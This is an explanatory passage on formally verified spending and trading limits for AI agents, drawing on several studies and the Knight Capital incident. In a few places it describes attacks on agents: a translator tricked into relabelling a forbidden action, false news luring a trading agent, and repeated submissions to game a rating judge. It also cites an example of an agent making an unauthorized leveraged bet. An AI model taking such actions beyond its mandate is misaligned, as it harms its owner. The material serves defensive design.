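A theorem that assumes something impossible is easy to prove, because any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a translation tool received a deliberately false step of algebra, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool translated the step into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the false step became provable. All the specially trained tools in that study made silent corrections of this kind, and the tools that were best at translating true statements made the most.

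Moon and Varshney found an empty rule in the results of their own pipeline, which starts from a template with a fixed set of fields and rules about what those fields may contain. One of their two test agents looks up documents before it answers, but the template had no field for lookups. In some runs, the language model that wrote the specification had access to the agent's code. It detected the mismatch and never wrote anything to the nearest matching field. Because nothing was written to that field, the rule about it was true whatever the agent looked up. Dafny accepted the proof, but the lookups had no protection.

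The specification had passed three quality checks. The first confirmed that it was well-formed Dafny. The second replaced the proof with an almost empty version, and the third introduced a plausible mistake into the proof. Passing each of these two checks required Dafny to reject the altered proof, since a specification that accepts an empty proof imposes no requirements. Dafny rejected both because the rest of the specification did impose requirements, but none of the checks tested whether each rule applied to anything.

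In other runs, the pipeline hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety rules. Moon and Varshney designed this barrier to prevent rules that merely describe what the code already does. It also avoided the empty rule, because the pipeline had to fit the agent to the template. To do so, the pipeline recorded lookups in an existing field as a stand-in. The runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 percent more tokens, since the model had to read the code. The evidence is weak, with only two agents and four runs, but the barrier takes so few resources that it is worth using anyway.

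### Testing a specification

Moon and Varshney propose a further check to catch empty rules, which is that every field a rule depends on has an entry in at least one reachable state. They have not tested it, but a model checker could do this with a search like the one it uses for violations. For the office card rule that every payment on a list goes to an approved seller, the model checker would look for a reachable state in which the list has at least one payment. If there is none, the rule protects nothing, perhaps because the program records its payments somewhere else. A solver can similarly test assumptions by looking for one set of values that makes them all true. It would find none for 3ˣ = 5 with x a natural number.

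A rule can apply to something and still be too weak. Mutation testing looks for this by damaging the program on purpose and checking that the proof fails. Here are two candidate rules for the office card, with four versions of the gate:

| Version of the gate | "No single order exceeds 2,000 euros" | "Charges never exceed 2,000 euros" |
|---|---|---|
| Counts charges and holds | True | True |
| Ignores holds | True | False |
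| Ignores holds and charges | True | False |
| Accepts every order | False | False |

The result of mutation testing depends on which changes the tester thinks of making to the gate. If the tester tries only a gate that accepts every order, both rules seem to work. Subtler changes reveal that the rule about single orders accepts gates that overspend. Mutation testing also cannot show that a rule is worth having, because a pointless rule, such as one requiring all chairs to be blue, could pass every test.

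When a policy has many rules, one may cancel another. Suppose the card's owner forbids purchases from sellers outside the European Union, and a colleague later adds a rule, with higher priority, that approves any repeat order. The gate now works like this:

> approve = repeat order ∨ seller in the EU

The symbol ∨ means "or". To test the owner's rule, a solver looks for an order that the gate approves even though the seller is outside the EU. It finds a repeat order from such a seller. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so this conflict cannot arise. But several prohibitions together might block every order, so it also helps to have the solver check that at least one order can get through.

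*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* tests this kind of search on 832 artificial sets of clinical rules, 612 of which contain a fault. In some of the faulty sets, a high-priority rule re-enables a drug that a safety rule has blocked. Z3 found all 612 faults, raised no false alarms and took an average of 3 milliseconds per set. A thousand random tests per set found 569. On a smaller selection with 20 faults, a panel of three physicians found 16 by majority vote, but only one of the four that required six conditions to coincide. People who review a long policy by reading it will probably miss conflicts like these.

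The language model GPT-5.5 also found all 612 faults, in about 6 seconds per set, so a strong model is a good reviewer. The solver's advantage is that when it looks for a kind of fault and finds none, it has proved that none exists. That proof depends on the software around the solver. At one point, this software reported "no fault" whenever the solver ran out of time, until the researchers noticed and fixed the bug. Every set of rules came with the property to check, so the experiment didn't test whether a person or machine would notice a missing property.

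### Finding the missing rules

Analysts use hazard analysis to look for missing rules by starting from possible harm. In one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they go through each action a system can take and consider how it could do damage if it happened at the wrong time, for too long or not at all. For the office card, they would consider paying the same invoice twice. The budget rule doesn't prevent that, because two payments of 300 euros for one chair can fit within 2,000, so they would propose a rule that allows only one payment per invoice.

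*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* used an automated version of this method for the medical records assistant. A direct request to a language model had produced 50 requirements. The hazard analysis produced 5,138 candidates, too many for anyone to review. The researchers took a random 4 percent, had a language model merge similar ones, and chose 20 of the results, which they split into 43 requirements. After they removed 5 duplicates, 38 were left.

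This suggests that hazard analysis raises many concerns that a direct request misses. But no medical expert judged whether those concerns were good ones, and 31 of the combined 88 requirements were out of scope, some because the assistant's tools made them infeasible. Hazard analysis seems most useful when someone who knows the domain can discard most of its output.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, instead has a human expert first write an ontology, a structured description of the things in a domain, what can happen to them and which policies apply. A language model then derives the agents' roles, and derives invariants from the stated policies and the preconditions of each process. Sterling divides the work this way, citing research in which language models were worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning from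 existing ones.

Describing the whole domain can show that a rule has to cover several agents together. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they total $105,000. In Sterling's design, the agents therefore only propose actions, and a central program with access to the total approves or rejects them.

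The evidence consists of Sterling's own case studies, which include medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws. It does not include a comparison with rules that people wrote another way. Sterling also acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly specified invariant as faithfully as a good one.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using an AI "formalizer" agent to show people what they are about to sign. It would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that obey the contract but look wrong. For the holiday, it might present a plan with the first night in Rome, the second in Oslo and the third in Athens. Most people would spot the problem at once, even if they could not read the formula. This would also help when the other side has drafted the contract and may have left gaps in its own favour.

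However, the formalizer has to show the right details. The travel contract records only the hotel, the night and the amount, so a summary of those records might not mention cities. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested the idea, but they recommend doing so with adversarial examples in which the contract allows something the parties did not intend.

### Honesty and appointed judges

Formal constraints cannot capture some requirements, however carefully people write them. Truthfulness, deception and manipulation depend on what a message means, so Moon and Varshney exclude them from their method. For example, the travel agency's agent might tell the family that a hotel is popular with parents. The gate receives the same text whether the remark is true, false, or true but a distraction from the commission.

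A constraint on actions can limit who receives a message and which files go with it. It can also replace the model's wording with fixed text. For example, one of the checks in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* displays a fixed summary after the airline's agent cancels a ticket. If the software fills in that summary from the database, the customer gets a correct account of the cancellation, whatever the agent writes elsewhere in the conversation.

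For other questions of judgement, the parties can appoint a fixed judge, as the travel contract does for hotel ratings. A proof can then use the judge's recorded rating like any other number.

The appointed judge can still give a wrong rating. A hotel could write its description to impress the judge, and every proof that relied on the resulting 8 out of 10 would still be valid. The rating is also final only for the evidence the judge saw, so new evidence can reopen the question. If a poor hotel has a 5 percent chance of passing with each new set of photos, and the chances are independent, an agent that can submit 20 sets has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore recommend testing the judge on borderline and misleading examples, limiting repeated attempts and specifying which evidence the judge receives. In the travel contract, the photos could come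 from the booking service or from earlier guests, so that the agency's agent can't choose what the judge sees.

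## What can be guaranteed for agents that pay and trade?

A gate can limit what an agent commits, because every payment and order has to pass through it. It can't control what other people do afterwards, such as what they will pay for a share tomorrow.

| A gate can bound this before the order leaves | This depends on other people |
|---|---|
| The total amount committed | Profit or loss |
| Who receives a payment | Whether the recipient delivers |
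| Which instruments the agent trades | Whether anyone will buy them back |
| The size and worst acceptable price of an order | Whether a better price was available |
| How much the agent orders in a day | How far those orders move the market |
| Whether a person has approved the order | Whether the approval was wise |

### One share, two limits

Suppose an agent may hold at most 100,000 dollars of one share and wants to buy 1,000 shares at 100 dollars. The gate accepts only limit orders, which state the highest price the agent will pay. Let x be what the agent paid for the shares it holds, and b the most that its pending purchases can cost. The gate admits an order for n shares at a limit price p only if:

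> x + b + n × p ≤ 100,000

The proof is the same induction as for the office card. When a purchase executes, at most its reserved amount moves from b to x. A cancellation lowers b, and a sale lowers x. If the gate did not count b, the agent could send the order again before the first one executed and end up with $200,000 of shares.

The limit "hold at most 100,000 dollars" has to apply to the purchase cost. If it applied to market value, a rise in the price from 100 to 110 would break the limit without anyone placing an order.

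Now suppose the owner also wants to lose no more than 5,000 dollars, and the agent plans to sell everything if the price falls to 95. If the price passes through 95, the agent sells there and loses 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 dollars. But bad news overnight could make the price drop from 100 to 80 with no trades in between. The agent then sells at 80 and loses 20,000 dollars, even though it followed the plan.

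Proving the loss limit requires an assumption about price moves. If the price never drops by more than J dollars between consecutive opportunities to sell, the first price at or below 95 is at least 95 − J. The loss per share is then at most 5 + J, which determines how many shares the agent can safely hold.

| Largest possible jump | Largest loss per share | Shares that keep the loss within $5,000 |
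|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | 1,000 |
| $2 | $7 | 714 |
| $20 | $25 | 200 |
| Straight to zero | $100 | 50 |

The first three rows also depend on somebody buying all the shares at that first price. The last row doesn't depend on prices or buyers, because the agent has only 5,000 dollars at stake. An agent that runs cloud jobs can reserve enough money to pay for a shutdown because the provider's price list limits how fast the bill grows, but shares have no such list.

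The owner could instead buy a put option, a contract that gives the right to sell at a fixed price. If the right to sell at 96 costs 1 dollar per share, the most the agent can lose is 4 + 1 = 5 dollars per share, however far the price falls. The guarantee depends on whether the option's seller can pay.

Even without a loss limit, an agent that buys 1,000 shares at 100 dollars with its owner's money cannot lose more than 100,000 dollars plus fees, because the price cannot fall below zero. A short sale, in which the agent borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, has no maximum loss because the price can rise without limit. If the agent shorts 1,000 shares at 100 dollars and the price rises to 250, it loses 150,000 dollars.

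A gate can prevent short sales by letting the agent sell only shares it owns, minus those already in pending sell orders. Otherwise, an agent that owns 1,000 shares could place two orders to sell 1,000 each and be short by 1,000 if both execute.

### When agents share a limit

Sterling's two purchasing agents each stayed within a budget but together exceeded it, and trading agents can do the same. Suppose a firm wants to hold at most $250,000 of one company's shares and allows three agents to hold up to $100,000 each. The firm can end up holding $300,000 even if there is a valid proof that each agent's gate enforces its limit.

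The firm could give each agent a limit of 83,000 dollars, which keeps the total at or below 249,000 without the gates communicating. This wastes capacity when one agent is busy and the others are idle. A single gate that tracks the total avoids this waste, but it must finish recording one order before it checks the next. Otherwise, if the total is 200,000 and two agents each request 50,000 at the same moment, both orders pass a check against the old total, and the new total is 300,000.

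A shared gate still can't make the agents' combined effect on the market harmless. The loss limit holds only if the price doesn't jump, and if all three agents plan to sell at 95, their sales may cause a jump by pushing the price well below 95. Ciliberto and colleagues develop their framework for one agent under one contract, so a firm using it would have to treat the other agents' orders as outside changes.

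### The payment ledger, applied to orders

The gate uses the office card's payment ledger to reserve the full amount of a payment before it sends the instruction, and the provider enforces that amount as a cap. Ciliberto and colleagues connect this method to two older ideas from database engineering. In the escrow method, a program reserves part of a limited quantity before using it, and in write-ahead logging, a database records a change before making it.

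The same method works for share purchases if the gate reserves the limit price times the number of shares, plus fees, and the broker never exceeds the limit price. However, because the ledger never lowers an entry, an agent that placed and cancelled 20 orders of $5,000 would use up a $100,000 limit without buying any shares. A trading ledger therefore has to release reservations. It can do so safely only after the broker confirms that the order can no longer execute, because an order may still execute while a cancellation request is on its way.

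### Can a proof satisfy a trading regulation?

US brokers already have to run checks before orders reach an exchange. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires both automatic checks and human supervision.

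| Requirement | What a gate can do |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, in total for each customer and for the firm | Enforce it, if it counts pending orders from every source |
| Reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, or that look like duplicates | Enforce it, once somebody defines these terms |
| Block trading in securities that are restricted for a particular customer | Enforce it, if the list of restrictions is correct |
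| Send surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades | Send the reports, but not act on them |
| Keep a written description of the controls, review them at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify them | Supply evidence for the people who do this |

Rashie claims that a Lean-based gate, the Lean-Agent Protocol, "directly" satisfies this rule. Aristotle, a theorem prover from Harmonic, would translate the firm's policies into Lean. For each order, a program called the Orchestrator would combine the order's details with figures such as the firm's available capital to form the statement Lean must verify.

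The proposal links to code and a demonstration but reports no test results. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon, which measured how long a Lean model of the permission language Cedar took to evaluate an access request, not how long it takes to prove that a trade complies with a bank's policies. Rashie's plan begins with a trial that runs the gate in the background and compares its verdicts with those of human compliance reviewers. This would measure how often the translation goes wrong, which is the most important thing to know about this design.

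The rule's text does not support the claim of direct compliance. A gate can cover the first three rows of the table, but a firm with a perfect gate and no annual review would still break the rule. The firm also has to choose "appropriate" thresholds itself, because Lean would enforce a $10 billion threshold as strictly as a $10 million one.

The rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control" concerns who controls the checks. The broker must control them itself, apart from certain regulatory checks that it may assign by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker. Rashie also argues that a filter based on a language model could not meet this requirement, because even one that blocks 99.9 percent of bad trades may miss some. But how well the controls must work is covered by a separate requirement that they be "reasonably designed", which is a lower standard than mathematical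 certainty. A proof would be good evidence of reasonable design, but the rule doesn't require one.

The translation can go wrong even with a simple policy. One of Rashie's examples forbids trades that exceed 10 percent of the firm's available daily capital. Lean accepts a translation that applies this limit to each trade separately, and it also accepts one that applies it to the day's total. If a firm starts the day with 1 million dollars, the per-trade version allows ten trades of 100,000 dollars, which together use the whole million, while the daily version allows only the first.

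Rashie calls the translation the system's main vulnerability, because an attacker might get Aristotle to give a forbidden action the name of a permitted one. Lean would then correctly verify the wrong statement. The proposed defences are a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols and a sandbox for the agent's code. The table should help. The sandbox would protect the firm's computers, but it would not stop a bad trade, because an approved order has to leave the sandbox to reach the market.

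### Knight Capital

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and the rule was in force when the broker Knight Capital suffered its loss on 1 August 2012. It therefore could not have been a response to that loss, although Rashie presents it as a response to disasters such as Knight's. The often-cited figure of 440 million dollars was Knight's first estimate of the loss, from a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Wagner's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) reports that Knight later raised the figure to 461.1 million.

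The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the official account. Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order (the parent) into smaller ones (the children) and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders that arrived at the eighth server activated the old function.

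Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter it relied on for this to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. As a result, on 1 August 2012 the function kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of stock it had sold short.

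Some constraints would have stopped this much sooner than others.

| Constraint | Effect on the unwanted orders |
|---|---|
| A maximum size for each order | Probably none, since the average trade was about 100 shares |
| A limit price within 9.5% of the market price | None; Knight had this check, but it did not apply to these orders |
| An automatic stop when the account's position reached $2 million | A stop after about a second, at the average pace |
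| Child orders never exceed their parent | A stop at the first surplus share |

Knight had assigned the $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. Employees were supposed to watch a screen, which did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders, the same flaw as in the first gate for the office card.

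The constraint in the last row is an invariant of the same form as the card's:

> shares traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares in the parent order

If a customer wants 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, a gate would block another child order for 100 because it would bring the total to 600. The SEC likewise faults Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

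The gate's position matters as much as the constraint. Knight had several checks before orders reached SMARS, and the 212 customer orders were legitimate. A gate like Rashie's, which checks an agent's request before passing it on for execution, would have approved all 212, and the router would have produced the same 4 million trades. The gate has to be the last program before the exchange, and it has to keep its own count of shares. A single gate should also cover all the servers, because a technician who forgets to update one of eight servers could also forget to install its gate.

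Automatic limits were especially important because Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

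Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. No constraint on Knight's orders could have guaranteed a particular effect on prices, though a cap on volume would have made a large effect much less likely. Exchanges have their own circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock after a sharp price change. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's note on the incident, quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that these helped contain the damage.

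### Proving that a decision followed the rules

Regulated firms must also show afterwards why a system made a decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. The agents look up credit records, apply the lender's policies and recommend whether to accept an applicant. Cases used to take two to three days. About four in five now finish the same day, and the rest go to a person.

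Each case has a log, and a program examines the log before saving the decision. It tests five conditions:

- Every event carries the case's number.
- The agent used only tools allowed for its role.
- Every policy it applied was approved and in force.
- The language model received no personal data.
- The log is sufficient to reconstruct the reasons for the decision.

Guda and colleagues prove that the program reports a case as complete if and only if all five conditions hold. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. Unlike most of the proofs discussed so far, this one has not been checked by a proof assistant. The theorem depends on five assumptions, and if any of them is false, the program may approve a case that broke the rules.

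| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every tool call and model call goes through the gate | A script calls a tool directly, so the log doesn't include the call |
| The log records everything the conditions mention | A missing field leaves a condition with nothing to test |
| The sources of permissions and policy status are correct | An administrator gives a role too many permissions |
| The software that removes personal data runs where the law allows | A cloud provider hosts it in another country |
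| Nobody can change the log | An attacker deletes an event |

Guda and colleagues consider a bypassed gate the most likely failure in practice, but the most serious failure in their deployment came from agents following an outdated policy. The lender had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but nobody had yet approved the new document for the agents to use, so they kept demanding the check. Internal auditors found the problem after the system's own monitoring missed it. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person when a newer version of a policy is waiting for approval.

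The theorem has two further limits even when every assumption is true. A complete log can record a wrong decision, and an agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use. Suppose a trading agent may buy any listed share, up to 100,000 dollars. An attacker who owns shares in a rarely traded company posts false news about it, and the agent spends the full 100,000 dollars buying the attacker's shares at 100 dollars each when they are worth 10. The policy permits both the tool and the amount, so the log passes, but the agent's owner loses 90,000 dollars.

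The owner could reduce this risk by tightening the mandate, for example by restricting the agent to heavily traded shares or rejecting prices far above the previous day's, though the price check relies on records that may be out of date. No list of permitted actions can rule out every bad reason for taking one of them, so the amount limit must be no more than the owner can afford to lose.

### Wallets, smart contracts and payment mandates

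An agent can't get around a limit enforced by the system that holds the money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold funds and release them only under its own rules. Suppose a contract holds 100,000 dollars in digital tokens and releases at most 5,000 a day. An attacker who takes over the agent can steal no more than 5,000 dollars a day, provided the contract has no bugs and the agent has no key that can change the rules.

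On some blockchain exchanges, the effect of a trade on the price can also be proved. Rashie cites researchers who used Lean to prove properties of exchanges such as Uniswap, where a pool holds x units of one asset and y of another, and trades keep the product x × y constant, apart from fees. If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars, the product is 100 million. An agent that adds 10,000 dollars leaves 100,000,000 ÷ 110,000 ≈ 909.1 tokens in the pool, so it receives about 90.9 tokens at an average price of 110 dollars. Somebody else may trade first and change the result, but the agent can set a minimum number of tokens to receive, and the trade fails if it would get fewer. Like a limit order, this limits how bad the price can be but doesn't guarantee a good one.

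Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a smart contract can enforce rules only on what happens on the blockchain. To pay for a hotel room, the contract needs an outside report that the room is booked, and even a genuine report can be wrong.

Card payments are getting comparable controls. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two protocols that record what a user has authorized. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user who is present for the purchase approves a specific shopping cart, and one who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" limiting what the agent may buy. In Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the user signs a set of constraints and the agent signs the final purchase. The payment network can then check the payment against the user's constraints, and the merchant can check the order, without either receiving all the other's data.

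These protocols could supply the capped instructions that the payment ledger needs. But a mandate for one purchase doesn't limit the total of several mandates, so the gate still has to add up their amounts. A third protocol, x402, lets a website request payment as part of an ordinary web exchange. It carries out payments but doesn't provide escrow, so other software has to hold the money if its release depends on a condition.

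### Compensation for what nobody can prove

For failures that a gate cannot rule out, Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding money and paying compensation when an agent's work goes wrong. They argue that technical safeguards cannot eliminate failures because agents behave randomly. This is true of the quality of an agent's work, but a gate can guarantee spending limits whatever the agent does.

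In their example, a user called Andy wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. A third party holds the agent's 2-dollar fee in escrow until the work is done. An underwriter charges Andy a 20-cent premium to accept the risk and requires the agent's provider to deposit 1 dollar as collateral. The system then releases the 10 dollars. After the agent submits the bank's receipt, an evaluator decides whether the agent did the job. If it did, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If it didn't, Andy gets the fee back, and the underwriter covers his loss up to an agreed limit if the policy covers that kind of failure.

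The rule for releasing the 10 dollars is itself a safety constraint that a gate could enforce:

> release allowed = approvals given ∧ (cover in force ∨ user accepts the full risk)

Hua and colleagues define cover as in force once the underwriter has approved the job and the user has paid the premium. By this definition, Andy is still covered if the provider then refuses to deposit collateral and he goes ahead anyway. But elsewhere they state that he bears the full risk in this situation. A model checker could find this conflict by searching for a state in which Andy is both covered and bearing the full risk, which would be much cheaper than discovering it in a dispute over a claim.

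#### The simulations

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. Let M be the money at risk, D the collateral and p the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The premium is:

> premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here λ is a margin for costs and profit. If 1,000 dollars are at risk, the collateral is 500 dollars, and the chance of failure is 10 percent, the premium is 50 dollars without a margin and 60 dollars with a 20 percent margin.

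| Pricing | Users who chose cover | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, no margin | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| Accurate estimates, 100% margin | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |
| Underwriter misses all the risk, no margin | 82.0% | Up to 91% | −67,483 |

Users seem best protected in the last row because the estimated risk is zero, which makes the cover free. The simulation lets the underwriter keep paying claims after its money has run out, which a real company could not do. Hua and colleagues identify pricing risk as the main difficulty.

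The reductions in losses also leave out the premiums users paid. In the 1,000-dollar example, the user's expected loss without cover is 100 dollars. Cover removes that loss for a premium of at least 50 dollars, so the user's net gain is at most 50 dollars, and it comes from the provider's collateral. The provider might raise its fee in response.

An underwriter needs a margin to cover its costs and survive bad luck. Hua and colleagues cite the loss of 1,412 in the first row as evidence of this need, but it is weak evidence. With accurate estimates and no margin, premiums equal expected payouts, so chance determines whether a single run ends in a profit or a loss.

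The simulation also treats failures as independent. But thousands of customers may use agents built on the same language model, and one misleading web page could make many of those agents fail on the same day. An underwriter that priced each job correctly could still go bankrupt. Hard limits reduce this risk. If a gate caps each customer's exposure at 1,000 dollars, 5,000 customers can never cost the underwriter more than 5 million dollars.

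In an interview for *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hua says that under the standard "user protection is deterministic, not probabilistic". The rules for payment are deterministic, but a user's protection also depends on the evaluator judging the claim correctly and the underwriter having the money. Lichtenberg's example is an agent that should convert 10,000 US dollars to Canadian dollars but instead loses them on an unauthorized bet with borrowed money. A gate that allowed only currency conversions would have blocked the bet, so nobody would have needed to insure against it. The user could then insure only against what the gate cannot prevent, such as a conversion at a poor rate or after the deadline, which should make the premium much lower.
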